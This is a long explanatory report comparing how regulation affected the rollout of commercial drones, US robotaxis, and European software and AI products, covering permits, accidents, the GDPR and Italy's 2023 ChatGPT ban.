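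The general rule took effect on 29 August 2016, about two years late. A business no longer needed individual approval if its pilot had passed a test and flew a drone of less than 55 pounds (25 kg) by day and within sight. Other flights required a waiver. The FAA granted 76 waivers on the first day, mostly for night flying, according to AIN's *FAA Issues 76 Waivers as Part 107 Drone Rule Takes Effect* (2016). In 2021 the agency amended the rule to allow some flights at night and over people without a waiver.

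### What happened at each step

Gettinger and Holland Michel (2016) counted the exemptions by month in *Analysis of U.S. Drone Exemptions 2014-2015*. The last row of the table comes from McNabb (2016), in the drone trade press.

| Period | What a business needed | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Exemption, plus a certificate for each flight | Fewer than 10 a month |
| April 2015 | Exemption only, for most flights below 200 feet | 178 in the month |
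| August to December 2015 | The same | 349 a month |
| January and February 2016 | The same | More than 500 a month |
| September 2016 | Test and security check | More than 8,000 security checks in two weeks |

Exemption approvals rose from 30 in March 2015 to 178 in April, just after the FAA stopped requiring a certificate for each flight. Drones can't have improved enough in a month to explain the increase. But several thousand applications were usually waiting, so the figures measure how fast the FAA worked rather than how many businesses wanted to fly.

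The FAA eventually granted 5,541 exemptions, according to its list *Section 333 Authorizations Granted*. Under the general rule, 8,000 people passed security checks in two weeks. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since one company might hold a single exemption and employ several pilots, and some of the 8,000 were probably already flying under exemptions. Even so, the case-by-case system had clearly been holding back a lot of people.

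The permission requirement was holding back fewer commercial drones than the FAA thought. In August 2016 the agency expected 600,000 within a year, Newser reported. At the end of 2025 the commercial registry contained 424,516 active drones, and about 493,000 people had a pilot certificate, according to the FAA's 2026 forecast. Some of these drones do no commercial work; in an FAA survey, 27 percent of commercial registrants had flown only for fun that year. Those who did any work averaged 206 working flights.

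That survey had a response rate of 22 percent, but it is the best available record of flights because most drone operators don't have to report them. No similar count exists from before 2016, so approvals and registrations have to stand in for flights.

### Cameras before crops and parcels

About three-quarters of the exemptions that Gettinger and Holland Michel studied listed filming, real estate photography or both. Construction, farming and infrastructure inspection each appeared in about a fifth.

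These lists overstate the variety of the work, because applicants often copied long lists of uses from one another. One in nine listed training, which the FAA did not yet allow. Of the 1,226 exemptions that listed only one use, 46 percent were for photography or film.

The rules suited photographers, who can take pictures of a house in a few minutes without losing sight of the drone, but were much less useful to someone inspecting a long pipeline. Areas needing inspection after a disaster may also stretch for dozens of miles, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the American think tank CSIS. The weight limit also excluded many crop-spraying drones, which still need individual exemptions.

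Photography would probably have come first anyway. Cameras are light, and a drone taking pictures near its pilot doesn't have to avoid other aircraft by itself, as a delivery drone does. Australia has had drone rules since 2002, and by late 2014 it had certified more than 180 businesses for work such as surveying and photography, according to UAS Vision's *GAO Report Outlines Challenges for UAS in National Airspace*. But Australian pilots also generally had to keep their drones in sight, so Australia's experience doesn't show what businesses would have done without that limit.

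### Testing and delivery abroad

*Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a 2015 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the United States with other countries. France had about 3,600 commercial operators in 2014, and Canada issued more than 1,600 approvals that year. Britain had 483 operators in early 2015, and Australia had just over 200. The United States, with a far larger population than any of them, had granted just over 500 exemptions by June 2015.

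Some American companies went abroad to test. Amazon told the auditors it was testing in several countries, including Canada. Insitu, the Boeing subsidiary that makes the ScanEagle, flew beyond the pilot's sight in Denmark in May 2015. The FAA had set up six test sites in the United States, but the operators of five said companies gained little by using them, because flights there needed much the same approval as flights elsewhere. One of the six opened a location in Iceland, where approval could take 10 days instead of more than 90.

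The best-known case of first use moving abroad was in delivery. Zipline, a California company, began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in October 2016. The American rule had taken effect two months earlier and allowed only flights within sight, so Zipline could not have run the same service in the United States without special permission. But Rwanda also had a government willing to pay and hospitals that were slow to reach by road, so Zipline might have started there whatever the American rules were. The company itself stayed in California, where it kept its engineers.

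### Why most drones are Chinese

The Chinese company DJI made about two-thirds of the drones listed in the American exemptions of 2014 and 2015. An American rival, 3D Robotics, made less than 8 percent. By 2026 China controlled roughly 90 percent of the world market for commercial drones, according to the FAA.

American flight rules can explain only a little of this. They restricted how Americans used drones from any manufacturer, so DJI lost American business customers just as 3D Robotics did. American hobbyists could buy drones throughout, and they often bought the same models that businesses later used. The most common series in the exemptions was DJI's Phantom, a cheap camera drone popular with hobbyists.

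China's strength in electronics manufacturing is a more likely explanation for its dominance in drones than the timing of American permits. China stayed dominant for ten years after the general rule opened the American commercial market, and the FAA notes that most American drone makers still depend on Chinese batteries, motors and circuit boards. An earlier commercial market might still have helped American manufacturers, if being close to their first business customers had taught them what to build.

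### The risk of collision

The FAA was cautious mainly because drones might hit aircraft with people on board. Pilots avoid one another partly by looking out of the window, but a drone has no pilot inside to look, and it is hard to see from another aircraft. Helicopters, gliders and crop dusters often fly below 500 feet, where most drones fly. UAS Vision describes one drone that nearly hit a police helicopter over New York and another that came dangerously close to a regional jet over Florida.

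The ban on business flights was a poor defence against such incidents because it did not apply to hobbyists. In 2012 Congress barred the FAA from writing new rules for hobbyists who met certain conditions. A professional photographer therefore faced much stricter rules than an amateur flying the same drone, although the professional had more to lose from an accident.

The FAA also argued that American airspace was unusually busy. The United States had more than 300,000 private and other non-airline aircraft in 2015, against about 20,000 in Britain and 8,400 in Australia. That is a good explanation for why Australia could move faster, but a weaker one for Britain, which had more than twice as many of these aircraft per square mile as the United States.

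The case for caution is much stronger for flights beyond the pilot's sight. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) explains that most drones with permission for such flights rely on position signals broadcast by other aircraft. They can't detect an aircraft that broadcasts nothing, and some gliders and very light aircraft have no electrical system to power a transmitter. Other sensors have problems too. Microphones pick up wind and traffic, cameras confuse aircraft with birds, and ground radar may have a short range.

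### The unfinished rule for longer flights

The FAA began work on a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight in 2021. In May 2024 Congress gave it four months to publish a proposal, but the proposal appeared on 7 August 2025, almost 11 months late. The White House began reviewing the final version on 10 July 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline.

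The main dispute is over which aircraft must give way. Drones must currently yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone. Some pilots of small aircraft object to broadcasting because they don't want the authorities to track them. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, blames the right-of-way dispute for the FAA missing President Trump's earlier deadline of 1 February 2026.

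Companies have been able to start flying drones beyond the operator's sight before the final rule. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for such flights, and companies were delivering parcels around Dallas and Fort Worth, often under these waivers. The final rule will not remove every obstacle, and industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call it a starting point for flying on a commercial scale.

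### Lost revenue and the interests involved

The drone industry presented the delay as lost business. One spokesperson told FedScoop that the delay would deny farmers and estate agents a technology that could "save time, save money and save lives". In 2013, the industry's main trade association, AUVSI, had forecast the economic benefits of opening the airspace. It expected farming to have the largest potential by 2015, but only 595 of the 2,732 exemptions granted by the end of that year included farming.

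An estimate of lost revenue based on that forecast would therefore probably be too high for those years. AUVSI could reply that farmers would have bought more drones if they could have flown them out of sight. That may be partly right, since heavier spraying drones later became common and made up about half of newly registered drones over 55 pounds in 2024.

AUVSI's members also stood to gain from faster approval, and only part of the revenue they lost was a loss to the country. If a film company hired a helicopter because it couldn't use a drone, the helicopter's owner received the money. The country lost the extra cost of the helicopter and the value of any films or inspections that nobody could afford to make.

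Pilots of small aircraft had the opposite interest. *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007), published by the private pilots' association AOPA, reports that AOPA had pressed the FAA to keep unregulated drones out of navigable airspace. AOPA's members would face the risk of colliding with drones and had little to gain from their commercial use. They also worried that more drones would lead to more restrictions on their own flights.

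### How many years each use lost

The ban could have delayed the first lawful flights for photography and other work within the pilot's sight by at most about seven and a half years, from February 2007 to September 2014. It probably held back few businesses at first. The number of British operators had grown every year since 2010, and the British regulator attributes this growth to drones becoming cheaper and simpler to fly.

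Comparing the United States with other countries gives a better idea of the delay to widespread use. Britain had 483 operators, and the United States needed about 2,400 to match that per person. It passed that number of exemptions around the end of 2015, some ten months after Britain. To match France's 3,600 operators, it needed about 17,500. It had far fewer before the general rule, but by early December 2016 the FAA had processed about 22,000 applications for pilot certificates. That puts the United States roughly two years behind France. Britain and France also had rules, so the delay compared with having no rules could be longer. On the other hand, some Americans flew for pay without permission, and official counts leave them out.

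It is harder to tell whether regulation delayed crop spraying by drone. Japanese farmers have used drones for spraying since the 1980s, so most of Japan's lead had built up before the FAA's 2007 notice. The FAA described that notice as a clarification of existing policy, so some restriction may be older. But American farms also have large fields that suit crewed crop dusters, which may have reduced demand for drones.

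Regular paid drone deliveries began in the United States in 2019, during a pilot programme, about two and a half years after Zipline started in Rwanda. Without the American limits, a company might have started in the United States even before 2016, which would make the delay longer than two and a half years. But the technology was also a serious obstacle. In 2015 Britain allowed flights beyond the operator's sight by any drone with an adequate system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, but its regulator did not know of any such system.

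| Use | Delay to first lawful use | Delay to widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Photography, mapping and inspection within sight | At most 7½ years | About 1 to 2 years behind Britain and France |
| Crop spraying | Unknown | Unknown |
| Delivery | About 2½ years behind Rwanda | No end date yet |
| Long inspections beyond sight | Unknown | No end date yet |

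## Self-driving cars: permits, accidents and the pace of the technology

Unlike small drones, self-driving cars were not ready when several American states first allowed them. The term here means cars that carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel, mostly as taxis ("robotaxis"). They arrived much later than their makers had forecast, and companies have sometimes blamed regulators. We can check this explanation by comparing American states, because some let companies run the cars almost freely while others required a series of permits or kept the cars out. If permits were the main cause of the delay, service should have started much earlier in the lenient states.

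### What companies forecast

| Company and year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Ordinary people could ride in its cars within five years | First driverless rides for the public in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without a steering wheel in a taxi service by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars giving most Lyft rides within five years | Almost none in 2021 |
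| General Motors, 2017 | Large robotaxi services in big cities in 2019 | First public rides in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Enough new cars within a few years for a million trips a day | About 70,000 trips a day in late 2026 |
| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | A handful in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each |

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, came closest. These failures are well known, so they probably make the industry's forecasts look worse than they were on average.

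Some of the forecasts assumed that regulators would approve, but most did not depend on any particular city. General Motors could have met its 2019 date in Phoenix, where it needed no special permit. The companies missed their dates mainly because the last part of the problem, handling rare situations, was harder than they expected. Engineers cannot list in advance every such situation, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

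### Who needed a permit

The federal government regulates how cars are built, and the states regulate who may drive them. MASSterList, a Massachusetts political news site, reports that 25 states had written their own rules for self-driving cars.

In 2015, Arizona's governor invited companies to test self-driving cars in the state. An order in March 2018 confirmed that a car could run with nobody inside if the company stated in writing that it met certain conditions. In September 2017, a Texas law allowed driverless cars that had insurance and could obey traffic laws, and barred cities from adding their own rules. Texas did not require state authorisation until 2026.

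Two agencies issue permits for self-driving cars in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first lets a company test with a safety driver (an employee who can take over), then without one, and finally lets it offer the car for public use. The Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The commission did not create a permit for paid driverless rides until November 2020.

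In December 2016 Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in test cars with safety drivers, without first getting the $150 testing permit. When the DMV cancelled the cars' registrations, Uber sent them to Arizona by truck. This was a clear case of relocation, though to another state rather than another country.

### Launch dates city by city

Waymo offers the best comparison because it took much the same technology to different cities. The table uses the date when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public. For California, "permission" means the permit to charge for those rides.

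| City | Permission | Driverless rides open to the public | Wait after permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | March 2018 at the latest | October 2020 | 2½ years |
| San Francisco | August 2023 | June 2024 | 10 months |
| Los Angeles | March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months |
| Austin | September 2017 | March 2025 | 7½ years |
| Atlanta | July 2017 | June 2025 | 8 years |
| Miami | July 2019 | January 2026, by invitation at first | 6½ years |

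Austin, Atlanta and Miami came after San Francisco and Los Angeles, though they should have come first if permits had been the main limit. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and Waymo's main rival, did not offer paid driverless rides in Austin until late 2022, five years after Texas allowed them and six months after Cruise had started charging in San Francisco.

The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo could open only a few cities at a time, and it had reasons to favour California, where its engineers worked and many people could afford the fares. California's permits may also have taken up staff who could otherwise have been preparing to open in Austin. But eight years is far longer than that diversion of staff could explain.

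The permits caused some delay in San Francisco. Waymo first carried its own employees there without a safety driver in March 2022, and the commission let it charge the public for such rides in August 2023. The permits therefore delayed paid rides by at most about 16 months, assuming looser rules would not have led Waymo to start the employee rides sooner. The commission spent about eight of those months considering the application.

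Arizona's leniency may also have led the first paid service to start earlier. Waymo opened its service in the Phoenix suburbs a month before California created a permit for paid driverless rides, and about 20 months before Cruise received the first one. If every state had copied California, the first paid service in the country might have started in 2022 instead of 2020. But Phoenix also has wide streets and little rain, so Waymo might have chosen it anyway.

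Arizona had allowed driverless cars on freeways for years before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix in November 2025, at the same time as in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo seems to have waited until it was confident in its cars.

Tesla also kept safety operators in its cars in Austin, where the law did not require them. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that they sat in the passenger seat there and behind the wheel in San Francisco, where the rules required it. Tesla evidently did not yet trust the cars to drive without an operator.

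### Cars without a steering wheel

Federal safety standards assume that a car has a human driver, a steering wheel, a brake pedal and mirrors. A manufacturer that wants to leave out the controls or mirrors needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 cars a year. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the limit to 100,000, but the Senate never passed it.

This rule clearly affected what companies built. In 2018 General Motors requested an exemption for a car with no steering wheel. It withdrew the request two years later after getting no answer, then applied again in 2022 for the Origin, a van with facing seats. In 2024 it shelved the Origin in favour of a modified Chevrolet Bolt, citing regulatory uncertainty and lower costs. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox continued with a similar design. It opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, a month after the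 federal regulator granted an exemption that did not let it charge fares.

The rule probably did little to delay the first robotaxis. Waymo installed its equipment in ordinary minivans and Jaguars, which met the federal standards because they still had all their controls. Passengers rode in the back and didn't use the steering wheel. The rule therefore mainly affected the design of the cars. It could have a larger effect on widespread use if purpose-built cars turn out to be much cheaper to make or run.

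### Two accidents and two companies

In March 2018 one of the test cars Uber had moved to Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on a phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. A Californian permit would also have allowed a test car with an inattentive employee at the wheel, though people sometimes cite the accident as evidence against Arizona's loose rules.

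Cruise's accident happened under the stricter system. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It objected to the danger posed by the cars and to Cruise's account of the accident, saying the company had at first shown it video only up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this, but a year later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service in every other state. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

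In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The suspension surely contributed, because Cruise lost its main market and more than a year of progress. But Cruise had lost more than $2 billion in 2023, and no law stopped it from continuing in Texas or Arizona. A company that had been more open with the DMV might have got its permits back much sooner.

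Waymo lost little from either accident. It started a paid service near Phoenix, with safety drivers, nine months after Herzberg's death. California let Waymo expand to Los Angeles five months after the Cruise accident.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had in similar conditions, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

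The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, found a smaller advantage. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. With this much variation, an average across Waymo's current cities may be a poor guide to the next one.

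Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data are much harder to sort through for self-driving cars than for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from old miles may not be a good guide to the current cars. The record is also too short to establish how often the cars kill people. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so only about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles of ordinary driving. Still, two analyses found far fewer crashes, and only very large errors would reverse that finding.

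Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. It suspended freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars had driven into closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It changed the software and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

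On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The agency wants evidence that they can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has given no date for lifting the ban. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Those were the only other places with freeway rides among the 13 areas where the company says it operates, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). City rides continued throughout the pause. Waymo may have agreed that the fault was serious, or may have wanted to avoid similar orders elsewhere. Either way, the pause shouldn't count entirely as a regulatory delay, because the cars could not handle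 these situations reliably.

### Where the law keeps the cars out

By 2026 Waymo was ready to open in more cities than it had permission for, so the law had become a limit in some places. New York requires drivers to keep one hand on the wheel. Companies can get an exemption for testing but cannot run a commercial robotaxi service (WGY, *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget*, 2026). In February Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow such services in the state's smaller cities because too few legislators supported it (Reuters, *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal*, 2026). New York City then let Waymo's test of eight cars expire on 31 March (Zipper, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, 2026).

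On 12 November 2026, a council committee in Washington, D.C., rejected a bill to legalise driverless taxis (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Massachusetts has no state law that explicitly authorises cars without a human driver. The governor dropped a provision that would have done so after a union of app drivers objected (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). A rival bill to require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle has not passed either, and the state senate sent it for further study in July 2026 (FastDemocracy, 2025, *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles*). In Chicago, Waymo is mapping the streets while a bill for a pilot programme is stalled in the Illinois legislature (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*).

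Washington is the clearest case of law delaying a service that was otherwise ready. Waymo announced in 2025 that it would open there in 2026, so the delay so far is at most about a year. It is less certain that the law held back service in Boston and Chicago, because both have hard winters and in February Waymo (2026) described its newest system as still being tested in some of the country's snowiest cities. In New York, Waymo had never tested without a specialist behind the wheel.

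Safety was not the main objection in most of these places. Janeese Lewis George, the likely next mayor of Washington, opposed rushing the law because of a "jobs crisis", in a statement reprinted in *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026). Illinois ride-hailing drivers have similar worries. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blames the city's mayor, taxi lobby and unions. A better crash record would therefore not necessarily open these places to self-driving cars, and a more dangerous technology that threatened fewer jobs might have met less resistance.

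### China and Britain

China's cities license robotaxis zone by zone, often with strong government support. In August 2022 the tech company Baidu received permission for paid driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing, two months after Cruise's permit in San Francisco and nearly two years after Waymo opened near Phoenix. By late 2025 Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week, roughly what Waymo had reported that spring. Similar services appeared at similar times under two very different systems of regulation, which fits the idea that the technology set the pace. But companies in the two countries learned from each other, so the cases are not fully independent.

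Britain passed a law on automated vehicles in 2024 but did not expect to put it fully into effect until late 2027. In 2025 the government brought forward small driverless pilots to spring 2026, and Waymo announced plans for London. Britain is five or six years behind Phoenix, but British law probably does not explain most of that gap. Waymo took more than seven years to reach Austin, even though state law allowed it to operate there, and it would probably not have reached London much sooner than it reached Texas.

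### The case for releasing imperfect cars

In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND argued that regulators should not wait for self-driving cars to become nearly perfect. They described two of the 500 futures they had modelled. In one, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average driver. The cars become 90 percent safer by 2035 and account for 80 percent of driving by 2060, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the law requires near perfection, so sales do not start until 2040. People then switch faster, and the cars account for 80 percent of driving in 2070, but they save only 580,000 lives by that year.

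A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from:

$$\text{lives saved per year} = \text{road deaths} \times \text{share of driving} \times \text{safety advantage}$$

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Self-driving cars that were 10 percent safer and did 1 percent of the driving would save 37 lives a year. If they were 90 percent safer and did 80 percent of the driving, they would save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes late, and early release matters mostly because it brings forward the widespread use of much safer cars. In these two scenarios, a rule that delays the first sale by 20 years delays the point at which self-driving cars do 80 percent of the driving by ten years.

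The argument depends on how fast the cars improve and why. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars learn largely from miles on the road, so holding them back also slows their progress. If engineers could improve them just as fast with small test fleets and simulation, the cars would meet a strict standard sooner, and fewer people would die during the wait. If the cars stayed only 10 percent safer for decades, early release would save few people. Kalra and Groves tried a range of assumptions, and early release saved more lives over 15 years in "nearly all conditions", according to the full study as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives, though in some scenarios the two policies were about equal.

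Waymo's experience supports only part of this. Its cars have driven 270 million miles, less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year, yet they already appear far more than 10 percent safer. Rapid improvement evidently did not require mass use. But the safer the cars are, the more harm each further year of delay does. Banning a car that prevents four-fifths of injury crashes does much more harm per mile than banning the barely safer car that Kalra and Groves had in mind.

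Kalra herself raised the main objection. A crash could cause a backlash that would "grind the industry to a halt", and that might cost more lives than waiting. She thought the right standard probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was then president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the study.)

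The two futures give a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be for waiting to save more lives. In the worst case for early release, a backlash would end self-driving cars for good before they had saved anyone, and waiting would carry no such risk. If the probability of a backlash is *p*, early release would then save 1.1 × (1 − *p*) million lives on average. This is less than the 580,000 saved by waiting only if *p* is more than about 47 percent. But in futures where the two policies save similar numbers, even a small chance of a backlash would favour waiting.

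So far accidents have damaged companies much more than the industry. Uber and Cruise left the business after accidents, while Waymo kept expanding. The industry has suffered less than nuclear power did after Chernobyl, but the Uber and Cruise accidents each hurt only one person, who was not a passenger. A worse accident is possible because the cars in a fleet run the same software, so a single fault can affect thousands of them at once.

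## Privacy law, AI rules and held-back releases: effects seen in software

A software company can open a chatbot to most of the world on the same day, while Waymo has to prepare for each new city. If a chatbot reaches Europe months late, the law is more likely to be the reason than it was for robotaxi delays. Software is also the closest comparison to advanced AI, and several of the products in this section are AI. But the evidence is limited. The most detailed studies cover a privacy law from 2018 and a four-week ban on one chatbot, and neither was meant to limit what AI could do.

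### Europe's privacy law and the missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became law in April 2016 and took effect on 25 May 2018. A company that handles personal data about people in the EU needs a legal basis, such as their consent, and may use the data only for the purpose it has stated. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

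*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until late 2017, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. By the end of that year the store had lost about a third of its apps, and the number of new ones had fallen by 47 percent.

The apps that left had only about 3.3 percent of all usage between them, so users probably lost little when they disappeared. The apps that developers never launched could matter more, but their usage can't be measured, so Janßen and colleagues looked at how many of each quarter's new apps became popular. If developers could predict which apps would fail, higher costs should have stopped mainly the failures and hardly changed the number of hits. If success was a matter of luck, hits should have fallen by the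 same percentage as launches.

The result was close to what would be expected if luck determined which new apps succeeded. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44 percent, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40 percent. Using a model of how readily people switch between apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the benefit to users would eventually fall by about a third.

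The more serious objection is that the GDPR may not have caused most of the losses. The study has no unaffected group for comparison, because the law applies to any developer with users in the EU. In the year after it took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers left the store, as did between 38 and 50 percent of apps from developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to the law's worldwide reach, but Google clearing out old apps everywhere would have produced the same pattern.

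*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, a reply to the study, argues that the study probably overestimates app exits because it lacks a control group and a key variable. In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the research, Martin and von Grafenstein find these doubts serious. Google was deliberately removing low-quality apps at the time, Apple's store had no comparable wave of exits, and Europe produced less than 18 percent of the Google store's app revenue. About half a million apps had already disappeared by the end of April 2018, before the law took effect.

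The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because launches fell by about half in Apple's store too. But launches had started falling in 2017, and in Google's store they kept falling, from roughly 200,000 a quarter before the law to 60,000 in 2020. A one-time rise in costs would more likely cause a one-time drop, so the market may also have been getting saturated.

The GDPR stopped some apps. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, but these removals and cancelled launches are easier to attribute to the GDPR than the million missing apps are.

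The GDPR may also have changed the apps that were still released. The share of new apps requesting at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts, fell from about 50 percent to 44 percent, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

### Investment in European start-ups

Several researchers have looked at venture capital (investment in young companies), because a start-up that can't raise money may never build its product. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere, up to April 2019. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26 percent relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). For companies that depended heavily on data, the fall was about 31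 percent. The effect was largest in the first six months.

Some of this money may have been invested elsewhere. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to deals in American start-ups. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13 percent, which was not statistically significant. If American funds put that money into companies at home instead, the comparison counts it twice, as a loss in the EU and a gain in the US, and so overstates the global loss. Martin and von Grafenstein note that European investment kept growing until 2021.

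German companies seem to have changed what they worked on more than how much they did. In studies that Martin and von Grafenstein review, sales of products that were new to the market fell by 0.9 percent after the GDPR, while sales of products new only to the company rose by 1.8 percent. Total innovation did not fall. Some of the "new" products may have been old ones altered to comply with the law. The data end in 2020, so they can't show whether the small loss of original products grew later.

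There is less evidence on AI itself. In one German survey, the share of information-economy companies saying that the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI rose from 13 percent in 2020 to 24 percent in 2024. In a 2024 survey by the digital industry association Bitkom, 52 percent of companies said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI. Bitkom's members would benefit from looser rules, and neither survey shows how much AI the companies would have used without the GDPR.

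Patents suggest a smaller effect. EU companies shifted slightly towards AI methods that need little data, and their total AI patents fell by 1.1 percent after 2018. These figures stop in 2021, before ChatGPT. One study of only 11 large American financial companies even found that those with more European business invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had forced them to organise their data. Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the law has probably harmed European innovation on balance, though they acknowledge that rigorous evidence is limited.

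### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched four months earlier. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. ChatGPT returned to Italy in late April, after OpenAI responded to these concerns. The ban came suddenly and applied to only one country, which makes it a good natural experiment.

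Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study programmers. They followed more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after, stopping before the Easter holiday. For each day, they recorded whether a user had done any productive work on the site, such as submitting code.

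The ban had no clear effect on overall output. Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) were about 10 percent more likely to be active in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced users were about as active as before but resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects.

This is less surprising given that ChatGPT was then unreliable at programming. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong. Beginners may have wasted time on mistakes they couldn't spot. ChatGPT may also just have distracted them.

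An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), studied about 8,000 professional users and found that the Italian users' output fell by around 50 percent for two working days, then recovered. The 2024 paper replaces that version and reaches a very different result, so the 50 percent figure is no longer good evidence that bans on AI tools reduce output.

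Many Italians also seem to have got round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) jumped within days, as did use of the Tor network. Both tools can hide what country a user is in. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use, and many employers prohibit such tools at work. But programmers could keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology and was not part of the ban.

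The study therefore measures what happened when programmers partly lost one tool for four days. A ban today might disrupt their work much more, since the tools have improved and people rely on them more. The April 2023 ban limited access to ChatGPT but did not make it less capable, and people elsewhere could use it throughout.

### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies have also kept some AI products out of Europe even though no ban required it. The table shows the lag between the first public release in the United States and the first in the EU.

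| Product | United States | EU | Lag | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Talks with privacy regulators |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None in the launch announcement |
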